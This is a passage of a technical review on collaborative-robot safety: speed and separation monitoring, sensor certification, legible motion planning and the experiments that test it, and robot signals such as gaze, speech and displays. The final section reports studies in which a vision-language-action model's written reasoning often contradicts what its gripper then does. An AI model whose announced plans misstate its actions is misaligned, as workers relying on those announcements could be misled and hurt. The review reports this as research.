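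The camera's saving of about 15 per cent over the scanner is less certain, because the test used one person and one task, and the camera system was not certified. Its separation distance also looks too short. The slowest network took up to 0.81 seconds to slow the arm, and Bricher and Müller allowed for the distance the person walks in that time but only 5 mm for the arm's own movement. At its top speed of 1.6 m/s, the arm could cover its full reach of about a metre in less time than that.

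Factory data are rarer. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) recorded where people walked around two working cells over several shifts, then used the records to choose a better size for the zone in which a person's presence stops the robot. In one cell, the zone's safety distance fell from 1.74 m to 1.44 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9 per cent across the two cells.

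A smaller zone also requires the robot to move more slowly. With Parma and colleagues' settings, that change would lower the permitted speed from about 1.2 to just under 1.0 m/s, so any gain would have to come from fewer interruptions. A large zone lets the arm move fast but stops it whenever someone walks past, so the best size depends on how many people do. Bajrami and colleagues couldn't find a third firm to try the system, partly because changing an approved zone requires a new risk assessment.

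Simulations and laboratory tests give larger numbers. Bajrami and colleagues cite work by Scalera and others in which zones that changed size continuously cut task time by up to 60.8 per cent compared with fixed ones. In a simulation by Parma and colleagues, an arm obeying the speed formula completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task in 15,000 seconds, while an arm whose controller predicted the person's movement (covered in a later section) completed 789. The simulation used a recording of a person who kept coming close to the arm, so the result is more relevant to a crowded bench than to a cell that people visit twice an hour. Bajrami and colleagues also cite a survey of German integrators in which 75 per cent said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve.

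### Detecting the person

All these distances depend on a sensor detecting the person. Both cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied used a laser scanner, which sweeps a flat beam around the robot. A scanner mounted near the floor detects a worker's legs but not an arm stretched over the bench, so the integrator has to add a large intrusion allowance. Most scanners also can't distinguish a worker from a delivery cart, so Himmelsbach and colleagues propose adding thermal cameras to keep the robot from slowing down for carts.

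Radar and 3D cameras can measure a person's position, which the continuous speed formula requires. The 2022 specification IEC TS 61496-4-3 sets design and testing requirements for stereo cameras that detect people as part of a safety system. Parma and colleagues report that sensors certified to track people in real time have since begun to reach the market.

Certified sensors differ in reliability. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* reports that the German firm Sick has a camera that measures distance by timing reflected light and is certified to performance level c (PL c). That level allows up to three dangerous failures per million hours. Motion and Mechatronics' *Robot Safety is Now 3D* describes an ultrasonic sensor certified to PL d, with fewer than 0.15 dangerous failures per million hours. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 sets binding minimum levels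 for safety functions. A function that runs from sensor to brakes can't be more reliable than its weakest part, so a single PL c camera is not enough where the standard requires PL d.

A sensor that is working properly can also get the person's position wrong. The four neural networks that Bricher and Müller tested had depth errors of 0.15 to 0.40 m. If the worker is 0.6 m away and the camera reports 1.0 m, the formula permits 0.56 m/s instead of 0.13 m/s. The uncertainty term Z_d is meant to allow for such errors, but it can't help when the network fails to detect the person, as happened in some poses. The controller then has no distance to use and lets the arm run at full speed.

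Fraunhofer's *protect ai based person detection* describes one response, which is to back up a learned detector with conventional motion detection, and acknowledges that the learned part is difficult to certify. Testing the finished installation also helps, and COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* describes a procedure that uses a high-speed camera to check whether the robot keeps its distance in a series of hazardous situations. People may also get around the sensor. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) reports that researchers examined this possibility after testing volunteers on a simulated assembly job in virtual reality.

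### Is the assumed walking speed too cautious?

The distance the person walks is usually the largest part of the separation distance, so anyone who wants a faster robot has reason to question the assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s. Most people walk more slowly. *Reference value on daily living walking parameters among Japanese adults* (Obuchi, Kawai and Murakawa, 2020) reports a mean speed of 1.30 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.10, from smartphone data on 8,429 people. *Validity of Linear and Nonlinear Measures of Gait Variability* cites 1.37 m/s for adults between 20 and 40. The worker at the bench hardly walks at all. If the controller could treat that worker as motionless, the formula would allow the arm to move at 1.0 m/s at a distance of 0.6 m, more than seven times the speed it allows now.

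But the walking studies measured people's usual pace, and someone hurrying to clear a jam moves faster. The 1.6 m/s isn't a worst case either. ISO calls the approach speeds in ISO 13855 "time tested", and the standard leaves out running, jumping and falling. A worker standing still can also thrust out a hand much faster than anyone walks.

Lowering the assumed walking speed to 1.3 m/s would gain little anyway. The permitted robot speed at 1.5 m would rise from 1.02 to 1.17 m/s, and the arm would still have to stop 0.45 m from the person. Halving the reaction time to 75 milliseconds would gain slightly more, allowing 1.19 m/s at 1.5 m and a stop at 0.37 m, without changing the assumption about how people walk.

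The stronger argument is for measuring the person's speed, as ISO/TS 15066 already allowed, instead of assuming it. This requires a sensor reliable enough for a safety function and some allowance for sudden movement, because a person standing still may lunge before the arm has finished braking. Even Parma and colleagues' predictive controller, which accounts for the person's acceleration, sometimes let the gap fall below the minimum when the person moved quickly towards the robot. Until a system can handle that case, assuming 1.6 m/s is a sensible default.

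## How can a robot's movement show what it is about to do?

Force limits and separation distances protect workers even when they don't know where a robot's arm is going. If a worker can tell early which hand the robot is bringing a screwdriver to, they can also open that hand and move the other out of the way. Lamps, gaze and speech, covered in the next section, can supply this information. The shape of the arm's path can also show its goal, and this needs no extra hardware because the arm has to move anyway.

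### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) sets out the account that most later work uses. It defines two properties of motion by the inferences people make when they watch someone act. A motion is predictable if it matches what a person who knows the goal would expect. For example, a worker who knows that the screwdriver is coming to the hand on the right will probably expect the gripper to go straight there. A motion is legible if a person who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from watching the motion.

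A predictable motion is also legible when the arm has only one place to go. But when the worker holds out both hands, the straight paths to them start out much alike. An arm that swings out to the right first makes its goal clear sooner, even though the worker wouldn't have expected the swing. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this with how people write a diary in their everyday handwriting but write more carefully when others have to read it.

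### Inferring the goal from part of a path

In this model, the observer expects the robot to move efficiently. C measures how inefficient a motion is, for example by the length of its path. Given a goal, the observer takes the probability of a motion to be proportional to exp(−C), so less efficient motions seem less likely. Bayes' rule then converts this into the probability of the goal given the motion.

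Strictly, this involves adding up every route the arm might still take to each goal. Dragan and Srinivasa use only the cheapest route, which works well when the cost is roughly quadratic. The result is

P(G | motion so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)).

S is the starting point and Q is where the gripper is now. C(S→Q) is the cost of the path so far, and V_G is the lowest possible cost of reaching goal G from a given point. P(G) is the probability the observer gave G before the arm moved, and Z scales the results so they add up to one. The more of a detour it is to pass through Q on the way to a goal, the more probability that goal loses.

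Suppose the gripper starts at (0, 0) and the worker's hands are at (0.2, 0.6) and (−0.2, 0.6), in metres. The cost is path length times a sensitivity of 20 per metre, so every extra 5 cm makes a path about 2.7 times less likely. The worker has no prior reason to expect one hand rather than the other. Both hands are 0.632 m from the start, so V_G(S) cancels, and so does the cost of the path so far, which is the same for both goals. Only the remaining distances d matter:

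P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−20 × (d_left − d_right))).

| Position of the gripper | Distance to the right-hand goal | Distance to the left-hand goal | Probability of the right-hand goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.15), on the direct path | 0.474 m | 0.515 m | 0.69 |
| (0.15, 0.15), on an exaggerated path | 0.453 m | 0.570 m | 0.91 |

Moving the gripper 10 cm further to the right takes the observer from a decent guess to near certainty. A path that runs straight to the second point and then straight to the hand is 0.665 m long, about 5 per cent longer than the direct path. In the model, the observer considers it about half as likely as the direct path, so the movement is more legible but less predictable.

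The probabilities depend heavily on the assumed sensitivity. At 10 per metre they would be 0.60 and 0.76, and at 40 per metre they would be 0.83 and 0.99. They also depend on the layout. If the hands were only 20 cm apart, the probability of the right-hand goal would be 0.55 when the gripper was a quarter of the way along the direct path.

### Scoring a whole path

A legible path should make the goal clear early, so the score averages the probability of the true goal G* over the whole motion and gives more weight to the beginning:

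legibility = ∫ P(G* | motion up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

A common choice for the weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the motion. If the gripper moves at constant speed and takes the same total time on both paths, the direct path scores about 0.74 and the exaggerated one about 0.83. The probability of the correct hand passes 0.9 about halfway through the direct motion and about 30 per cent of the way through the exaggerated one. In a two-second movement, the worker would know about 0.4 seconds sooner.

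Dragan and Srinivasa's planner starts from the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it in whatever direction raises this score. These adjustments make the path bulge away from the wrong goal. Film animators have long used this kind of exaggeration, but nobody programmed it into the planner. Two 2026 papers on how people correct robots, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* and *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, still use the score, with path length as the cost.

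### Do people read the motion as the model predicts?

The first test, from 2013, had 432 participants, recruited online. They watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two objects close together. For each of the three, the researchers prepared one path that scored higher on predictability and another that scored higher on legibility. They slowed the videos down and cropped out the human actor's head so that participants could not use the actor's gaze as a clue.

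Some participants were told the goal, drew the path they expected and then rated from 1 to 7 how well each video matched it. On average, they rated the predictable path 0.8 points higher. The difference held for the dot and the human, though the printed p-value for the human, 0.28, would not be significant and is probably a misprint. It did not hold for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, each gave a different answer. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to avoid the other object, and another expected HERB to move one joint at a time.

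The other participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, they averaged 6.75 for the legible path and 5.73 for the predictable one, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. The advantage was statistically significant but small, and the type of path explained about 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

The HERB result is a problem for the model because both of its scores depend on a cost function that matches what the observer expects. It is reasonable to assume that observers expect a dot on a screen to go straight to its goal. People's expectations differ for a jointed arm with an odd shape, and a planner that uses the wrong cost function may exaggerate the arm's motion in a way that means little to the person watching.

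### When exaggeration becomes confusing

The formula has no built-in limit on exaggeration. Suppose the workbench arm swings its gripper a metre to the right, to (1.0, 0.15), before coming back to the worker's hand. The path is three times as long as the direct one, and the formula gives the right-hand goal a probability above 0.999. A real worker would more likely conclude that the arm was broken or was fetching something else. The formula leaves out these possibilities because it only compares the goals on its list.

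Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore restricted the planner to a trust region, a set of paths ordinary enough for the model to be believable. The planner maximises legibility subject to C(path) ≤ β, where β is the highest path cost allowed. In the workbench example, a limit of 0.70 m on path length would allow the mild detour but rule out the extreme one.

An online experiment tested where the limit should be, with 297 usable responses from 320 people. Each person saw a dot move along one of seven paths, from the predictable one to one with β = 320. Legibility rose until β = 40 and then levelled off, without the significant fall that had been expected at higher values. But at β = 320, people tended either to answer almost immediately or to wait until the end, which suggested that the middle of the motion had confused them.

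A follow-up with 90 people tested this by showing only the first half of the motion. Viewers were more often right, and more confident, at β = 40 than with either the predictable path or the most exaggerated one. Those who saw the β = 320 path were also much more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal. (The paper prints a p-value of 0.45 for the difference in confidence between β = 40 and β = 320, but the test statistic next to it corresponds to about 0.02.)

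These studies are good evidence that a limit exists, but an integrator can't take its value from them. The value 40 comes from one dot, one layout and one cost function. Dragan and Srinivasa list choosing β for a new situation as an open problem, along with finding the right cost function.

Exaggeration has other limits. If the arm has three possible targets in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the direct path, because a swing to either side would suggest one of the others. Near an obstacle, the planner may move the arm closer to it than people expect to make clear which goal it is heading for. At a workbench the obstacle could be the frame or the worker's elbow, so the limits on contact and distance have to override the legibility score. A safety filter that bends the path could then remove the swing that made it legible.

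### Fetching cups with a real robot

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether recognising a robot's goal helps people work with it in person. Eighteen people filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and collect matching ingredients from colour-coded bins.

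Each participant did the task three times, and the robot used predictable, legible or functional motion in a varying sequence. Functional motion, as the researchers called it, reaches the cup and avoids collisions but may take an indirect path. All three kinds of motion took the same time. The main test was the third order of each round, when the cups were close together and far from the robot.

Coordination time, from the start of the robot's motion until the person knew which cup it was reaching for, was 33 per cent shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion. It was shorter for 17 of the 18 participants, and 12 preferred the legible version. In the orders where the cups were well apart, the two kinds of motion worked equally well, as the theory implies.

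Fifteen people finished the order faster with legible motion, but the average difference in time was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The videos showed that this was because some people guessed the cup early but then lost part of the time they had gained by repeatedly looking back at the robot to check. Practice might fix this, but the experiment was too short to show it.

Functional motion did much worse than the other two. One participant called out "Wait for me!" while trying to catch up with the robot, and another complained that it had "tricked me". But the researchers had generated several functional paths and chosen the least legible, so the comparison doesn't show how bad wandering motion usually is.

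In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, a doctoral thesis, Dragan (2015) concludes that predictable and legible motion improve task performance and increase trust and comfort. This is a fair summary of how the two compare with functional motion, but they differ less from each other. Both received the same ratings for safety and comfort, and their other ratings, including trust, did not differ significantly.

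Participants also rated legible motion as more predictable, although the robot had taken a less direct route. The researchers suspected that people were rationalising, believing they had expected the motion because it had made their job easier. In an online follow-up, 16 people who only had to say which motion matched their expectations chose the predictable one about 70 per cent of the time. Factory workers asked whether an arm "moves as expected" may therefore rate how easy it is to work with instead of how predictable it is.

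Legible motion may add little to an ordinary scripted handover. Dragan and colleagues suggest that functional motion could be enough for repetitive factory tasks where everyone's role is known. If the screwdriver always comes to the same hand, the worker soon learns to expect it there. Legibility matters more when the destination changes from one job to the next.

### The motion has to be visible from where the worker stands

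All of these planners assumed an observer who could see the robot's exact position. A worker sees the arm from one side, with poor depth perception and perhaps a panel in the way. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) instead projects the path and the goals onto the flat image the observer sees and calculates the cost there.

This can change the direction of the exaggeration. When an observer sees two bottles side by side from above, swinging the arm to the right shows that the robot is reaching for the right-hand one. An observer watching from the side would barely notice that swing, but would see the further bottle as higher, so the planner lifts the arm instead.

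When the robot is hidden from view, the model assumes that the observer estimates its probable position from the last point where it was visible. Exaggerated motion that the observer can't see doesn't help them, so the planner keeps the hidden part of the path nearly straight and exaggerates the visible part.

The researchers tested each idea on viewers recruited online. In one test, 94 people watched a moving dot with part of the scene hidden, and those who saw the adjusted path gave earlier and more confident correct answers (p = 0.010). The result was similar but weaker when 196 people watched a side view with nothing hidden (p = 0.040). Scores fell for both paths near the end, when the dot came down towards its target. Several viewers thought it was changing goals, because they had taken its rise to mean a further target and now took its descent to mean a nearer one.

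The largest improvement came with a simulated arm, which 189 people saw from the side and 89 from a three-quarter view, but these results were also the most worrying. People guessed the goal correctly 20 per cent of the time with the ordinary legible motion and 44 per cent with the adjusted motion. If they were choosing between two bottles, as in the paper's illustrations, random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. In that case, the exaggeration in the ordinary legible motion misled people, and the adjusted motion was no better than chance. Nikolaidis and colleagues accept that arm motion alone may not be enough from some viewpoints, and suggest moving the robot's head and torso as well.

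Showing intent is harder still when two workers share a bench, because a movement that is clear to one may mislead the other. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) extends the planning to several observers. The person also has to be watching the robot, and someone lining up a screw is not. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), a study of robots in hallways, reports that distraction changes the effect of legible motion.

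### Do people exaggerate, and does it help?

If exaggeration is a natural way to show intent, we would expect people to exaggerate when they want to be understood. Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, asked 14 people to reach for one of two bottles 5 cm apart. The experimenter ignored them in one condition and watched them in the other, where they had to show which bottle they wanted through the motion alone.

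People hardly exaggerated their movements, except in a few layouts where one bottle was partly behind the other. An earlier study that Kebüde and colleagues cite had measured sideways deviations of at most 1.6 cm. Instead, people slowed down, with the average reach time rising from 650 to 750 milliseconds, and opened their hands fully earlier in the reach. Many also changed their grip, such as by taking the further bottle from above. Two of the five participants in the pilot study already knew the research on legible robots, and they did produce the big sweeping motions it describes.

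Kebüde and colleagues then gave the same cues to a simulated robot arm and showed 96 videos to 30 people, who tried to name the target as early as possible. A correct answer was scored as the fraction of the video that had played when the viewer gave it, and a wrong answer scored 1, so lower scores were better.

| Cues in the robot's motion | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| Exaggeration only | 0.63 |
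| Slower motion and changed grip | 0.46 |
| Exaggeration and changed grip | 0.49 |
| All four (the above plus early hand opening) | 0.44 |

Exaggeration alone made people worse at guessing. It did no harm when combined with a changed grip, and the best result included it. The benefit of slowness is less certain because the score is a fraction of the video's length, so a slower motion can improve the score even if people take just as many seconds to recognise the target.

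Kebüde and colleagues describe two other studies that provide evidence against curved motion. In one, "straight" motions conveyed intent better than curved "legible" ones. The other, a 2016 comparison by Christopher Bodden and colleagues, found no single best solution and reported that simpler motions could be as expressive as legible ones, depending on how human-like the robot was.

Part of the explanation may be that the formula, in the worked example, uses only the gripper's position and ignores its heading. Someone who mentally extends the gripper's line of travel would pick the correct hand almost immediately on the direct path, because the gripper is pointing at it. On the exaggerated path, the gripper initially points well to the right of both hands. If people rely more on heading than on position, a straight path could be more legible.

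Defenders of exaggeration have reasonable replies. Kebüde and colleagues point out that their viewers saw a flat video from a single viewpoint, and that the arm exaggerated only sideways. Nikolaidis and colleagues found that an unadjusted swing fails under those conditions. The path was also a fixed curve based on one participant's motion, and was neither adapted to the scene nor kept within a trust region. People don't exaggerate, but that doesn't show that robots shouldn't, because a human hand can convey a lot through the shape of its grip and a two-fingered gripper can't.

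The tea experiment is still the best evidence for exaggeration, because people worked with a physical robot and nearly all of them recognised its goal sooner. But it involved only one robot and 18 people, and the advantage came from a layout designed to be ambiguous. An integrator would do better to test a modest exaggeration with the workers in their usual positions than to assume that a higher legibility score means a clearer motion.

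### Does imitating people produce legible motion?

The planners described so far know the list of goals and calculate a path. A learned policy may have only examples to learn from, with no explicit goal list or cost function. A robot trained on human demonstrations might pick up whatever makes human motion easy to read.

In *Legibility Diffuser*, Bronars, Cheng and Xu (2024) provide the most direct test. They used a diffusion policy, a learned policy that starts with random noise and removes it step by step to produce a sequence of robot actions. They trained it on motions people had recorded by controlling the robot remotely, including both direct reaches and wide swings. They then compared ordinary imitation with a version they steered towards legible motion.

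In the block task, the arm reached for one of two blocks, and scores ran from 0 for the least legible demonstration to 1 for the most legible. In the kitchen task, the robot moved several objects, and the score depended on how early it touched the object that revealed its goal.

| Task | Average demonstration | Ordinary imitation | Steered policy | Legible reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, real arm | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
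| Blocks, simulated | 0.45 | 0.77 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| Kitchen, easy | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Kitchen, medium | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Kitchen, hard | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

Except with the simulated blocks, ordinary imitation produced motion about as legible as the average demonstration. This is expected, because the policy learns to reproduce the mix of motions in its data and isn't trained to prefer the clear ones. Imitation can produce legible motion if the demonstrators moved legibly, but Kebüde and colleagues' results suggest that most people won't exaggerate their movements even when asked to make their intent clear. People operating a robot remotely to collect training data have even less reason to exaggerate.

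The steering happens when the policy runs, without retraining. At each step of removing noise, the policy makes one prediction ε for the true goal, one for the wrong goal and one for no goal at all, and combines them as

(1 + w) ε(true goal) − αw ε(wrong goal) − (1 − α)w ε(no goal).

The weight w sets how strongly the policy moves away from what it would do for the wrong goal. Values of α near 1, which direct nearly all of the steering against that goal, worked well. Bronars and colleagues reduced w as the motion went on, because strong steering throughout drove the arm into situations unlike its training data, from which it often failed to recover. With this reduction, the real arm succeeded 97 per cent of the time, the same as without steering. Steering could not produce legible motion in the hard kitchen task, because the demonstrations contained almost no examples of it.

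None of these scores came from people. For the blocks, the score rises with distance from the wrong block, which is nearly what the steering produces, so a high score doesn't show that a worker would recognise the goal sooner. The 1.14 in simulation could even be a bad sign, since it means the motion was more exaggerated than the most legible demonstration. In the trust-region experiments, exaggeration helped only up to a point and then started to confuse people.

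More recently, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, trained a policy whose motion can be adjusted from deliberately ambiguous through predictable to highly legible. At its most legible setting, it roughly matched the steered policy of Bronars and colleagues, and an ordinary diffusion policy again scored lower. In one three-dimensional task, the scores for distance from the wrong goal were 3.88 for the new policy and 3.05 for the ordinary one. The training paths were computer-generated curves, and all the tests were in simulation.

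*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that exaggerates a robot's motion only when its goal could be confused with another. The system draws an ellipse around the route to the goal and checks whether another possible goal lies inside. If one does, a small add-on network pushes the main policy towards legible motion. If none does, a second add-on network pushes it towards the shortest path. The main policy itself stays unchanged.

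When the blocks were close together, Bronars and colleagues' steered policy stayed furthest from the wrong block but scored 0.13 for efficiency, against 0.67 for ordinary imitation and 0.43 for the new system. When the blocks were far apart, the new system scored 0.80 for efficiency and ordinary imitation scored 0.65. The new system is a sensible compromise for a workbench, where a long swing with a screwdriver wastes time and may bring the tool closer to someone. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) also notes that planners almost always have to balance legibility against cost.

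Jacquet Crétides and colleagues also ran their policy on a real arm, where generating a motion took about five seconds on average, nearly all of it in the underlying diffusion policy. If the arm stands still for five seconds before each handover, a person gains little from recognising its goal a fraction of a second sooner. The team had not yet tested the motion on human observers.

Other researchers train a model of the observer on people's guesses about where a robot is going. That could address the problem seen with HERB, because the model would learn what people expect of a particular arm instead of assuming they expect a straight line. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), on robots that a person and a computer control together, scores each action separately by dividing its probability under the intended goal by its highest probability under any other goal. A learned policy that chooses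 its motion a few steps at a time could use a score like this without first planning the whole path.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how legible a vision-language-action (VLA) model's motion is. The methods above would not transfer directly, because they need a list of the wrong goals as well as the right one. A VLA model told to "hand me the screwdriver" has no such list, so another component would have to work out which hands, tools or places the worker might confuse. Legible motion could also matter more than it does with a scripted arm, because the worker can't rely on having seen the path before. For a first test, researchers could reuse the 2013 method by filming the arm from the worker's position, letting people stop the video when they think they know the goal, and comparing their answers with those for a scripted arm.

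## Do lights, gaze, speech or displays tell people more than movement does?

An arm's path reveals its goal only once the arm is moving, and only to someone who is watching it. A lamp, a turn of the head, a spoken sentence or a projected line can signal the goal earlier. These signals can also tell people things that movement can't, such as whether the gripper has a firm hold on a panel or whether the robot needs help. But a lamp shows only what someone programmed it to show, so it can be wrong about what the robot is doing, while people watching the arm can see where it actually is.

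### Lights and sounds

A lamp suits facts with only a few possible values, such as whether the robot is moving or waiting, whether its gripper is open or closed, and whether it is working normally or needs help. A worker who has learned the colours can read it at a glance. Wagmann, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Skin*, review earlier uses of light to show a robot's state, direction and next action, and conclude that light can't convey much information. To show which part of the worker's arm the robot is about to touch, a lamp would need a separate colour or blink for each part, and the worker would have to remember the code while working.

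A worker who is looking at a screw can still hear a beep. A beep signals timing well but conveys little else, and factory noise can drown it out. If it sounds in every cycle, the worker will probably stop noticing it.

### Where the robot looks

Gaze can show a goal because a head points at one place at a time, and a shift in gaze can signal timing. In *Meet Me where I'm Gazing*, Moon, Zheng and colleagues (2014) measured the effect of gaze on handovers. They first filmed 120 handovers of water bottles between 12 people. In 68 per cent of these, the giver looked at the place where the bottle would change hands and never at the receiver's face. In 13 per cent, the giver looked there and then glanced up as the receiver touched the bottle.

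The researchers programmed both patterns into a PR2, a two-armed robot with a head that turns, and added a third in which the head stayed pointed at the floor. They analysed data from 96 people, who took a bottle from the robot whenever it felt right to them. The robot's movement lasted 2.02 seconds.

| Where the robot looked | When people began to reach, on average |
|---|---|
| At the floor | 2.54 s |
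| At the handover point | 1.91 s |
| At the handover point, then at the person's face | 2.26 s |

When the robot looked at the handover point, people reached for the object slightly before its arm had stopped, 0.63 seconds sooner than when it looked at the floor. The other differences were not statistically significant. Moon and colleagues suspect that some people who saw the robot look up paused to return its gaze. *Human behavioural responses to robot head gaze during robot-to-human handovers* (Zheng, Moon and Gleeson, 2014) examined video of 97 people frame by frame and found that the robot's head also changes where people look, which accounts for some of the unexpected results.

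The gain is larger than the 0.4 seconds that the legibility formula predicted for an exaggerated path, although that figure was calculated, not measured. The gain may not carry over to a workbench. A robot staring at the floor is an odd baseline, and an arm with no head might do better. The timing results also come only from each person's first handover, because people reached sooner the second time whatever the robot did. Moon and colleagues expect gaze to matter less to people who know the robot, and a factory worker might take the same screwdriver from it hundreds of times a week. Twelve participants who had seen the robot look up praised it for doing so, but another twelve noticed no difference between the handovers.

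Gaze also fails when nobody is looking at the robot's head. In *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers Improve Compliance With Gaze Communication*, Admoni, Dragan and colleagues (2014) point out that a handover draws people's attention to the robot's hand and away from its eyes. They made a robot hold on to an object until it had finished its gaze cue. The delay drew people's attention back to the head, and more of them noticed the gaze and followed it.

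### Speech

Speech can convey a goal, a reason, a doubt or a request for help without the worker having to learn a code, but it is slow. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, "I'm bringing the screwdriver to your right hand" takes just over three seconds to say, while the PR2's whole movement took two. The robot would have to speak before it moved or say much less.

Shorter spoken messages are more ambiguous, since "left" could mean the worker's left or the robot's. Noise can also drown out speech, and a worker who misses a sentence can't look back at it as they could at a lamp. Speech therefore suits rare events better than routine ones. "I can't find the screwdriver" takes three seconds to say, but no lamp or arm movement would convey it as clearly.

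### Displays on the robot, on the bench and in a headset

Wagmann and colleagues compared a display directly with movement and gaze. They imagined a robot whose skin works as a screen and shows a live picture of the part of the person's body about to come into contact with it. Twelve people tried this in virtual reality. They had to work out whether the robot was about to touch them or was inviting them to touch it, with which hand, and where on the arm. There were 24 possible answers.

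| What the robot used | Correct answers | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Movement and gaze | 82% | 5.1 s |
| Display, with the robot still | 97% | 2.3 s |
| Display and movement | 94% | 2.9 s |

In this study, people learned more from the display than from movement, and sooner. All twelve participants found it hard to distinguish between neighbouring targets using only the robot's reaching gesture. Ten of the twelve preferred one of the display versions, though several found gestures more natural.

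However, the conditions favoured the display, because the participants had nothing to do except watch the robot, and the robot moved straight towards its target without the exaggeration a legibility planner would add. Even so, the robot's body sometimes hid the screen once it moved, and its curved surfaces distorted the picture.

A projector can draw the arm's planned path on the bench, but bright light washes the picture out and objects block the beam. A headset avoids both problems if the worker is willing to wear one. In an early study, Eric Rosen and colleagues found that people were better at judging whether an arm's planned motion would hit blocks on a table with a headset than with a flat screen. In another, Michael Walker and colleagues found that showing a drone's planned flight in a headset helped people work around it.

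In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) added surprises unrelated to the robot's planned path. Thirty people moved around a cluttered room with a four-legged robot, solving word puzzles at the stations it found. Half wore a headset that showed the next 4.5 m of the robot's path as arrows on the floor, and the others saw the same arrows on a phone map. The researchers interrupted the task three times to ask participants about the robot and the room.

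At the first interruption, 13 of the 15 headset wearers knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 phone users. But the headset didn't help people predict where the robot would go next or whether it could hit them. It also didn't help them notice a toy car, an obstacle at head height or a person walking in. The eye-tracking results may explain this, as both groups spent just under 30 per cent of their fixation time on the physical room. The headset wearers looked at their map much less than the phone users did, but spent about 28 per cent of the time on the graphics drawn over the room.

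The experiment suggests that a glowing line beside a worker's hands could distract the worker from the screw. It doesn't show whether displaying a path is better than not displaying it, because both groups had the same information.

### Does a learned policy do what it announces?

In a scripted handover, the programmer can attach the announcement "moving to your right hand" to the instruction that moves the arm there, so the announcement is true unless the system malfunctions. A learned policy has no such instruction to attach an announcement to.

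Many policies produce a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk. As *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes, the robot executes only the first part of the chunk, and then the policy computes a new one from fresh sensor readings. DeepThinkVLA, a VLA model that writes out its reasoning before it acts, produces ten actions at a time. At 20 actions a second, ten actions last half a second, and an arm moving at 0.24 m/s travels 12 cm in that time. A projector could show those 12 cm fairly accurately, but any line beyond them would be a guess, because the policy has not yet computed those actions.

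The robot's chunks of planned actions could also control a lamp that means "unsure". In successful runs, the unused end of one chunk usually matches the start of the next, while in failing runs the two diverge. *VLA-FAIL* uses this mismatch, scaled by the robot's speed, to detect failures. A lamp controlled by the same measure would be based on the robot's actions rather than on a description of them.

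Some models predict the outcome of their actions as well as the actions themselves, but displaying these predictions on a screen to show a longer plan could mislead workers. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) gives examples in which such a model wrongly predicted that the robot would grasp an object or that its arm had a clear path.

Designers may also want to display a VLA model's written reasoning, especially as new EU rules will require some machines to communicate their planned actions. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a model that writes a plan before it moves. On familiar simulated tasks, its plans were always correct, and most failures happened because its actions didn't follow the plan. For example, the plan might be to pick up the soup, but the arm would pick up the cream cheese.

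Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, measured the mismatch in DeepThinkVLA, also in simulation. About 81 per cent of its reasoning texts stated an intention to grasp or release something. Over the next ten actions, the gripper's fingers moved more than 2 mm in the stated direction in 9.0 per cent of these cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9 per cent and hardly moved in 76.1 per cent. When the text announced a release, the gripper closed 23.7 per cent of the time and opened 8.7 per cent of the time, so a worker reaching for a screwdriver would do better to ignore the announcement.

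The 76 per cent probably overstates the problem, because text that mentions a grasp while the arm is still approaching is early rather than wrong, and a gripper that is already closed can't close further. Movements in the opposite direction are harder to explain this way. Karnik and colleagues also replaced the model's reasoning with other text and ran the same 100 episodes with each replacement.

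| Text given to the model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Reasoning with the action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| No reasoning | 91% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Changing the text did change some gripper commands, but not in the direction that the words implied.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* that text could steer the same model. When they swapped the object names in its instructions, giving it the wrong task, its success rate collapsed. They then kept the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning the model would have written for the right one. The success rate rose by 47.8 percentage points but remained 38.0 points below normal.

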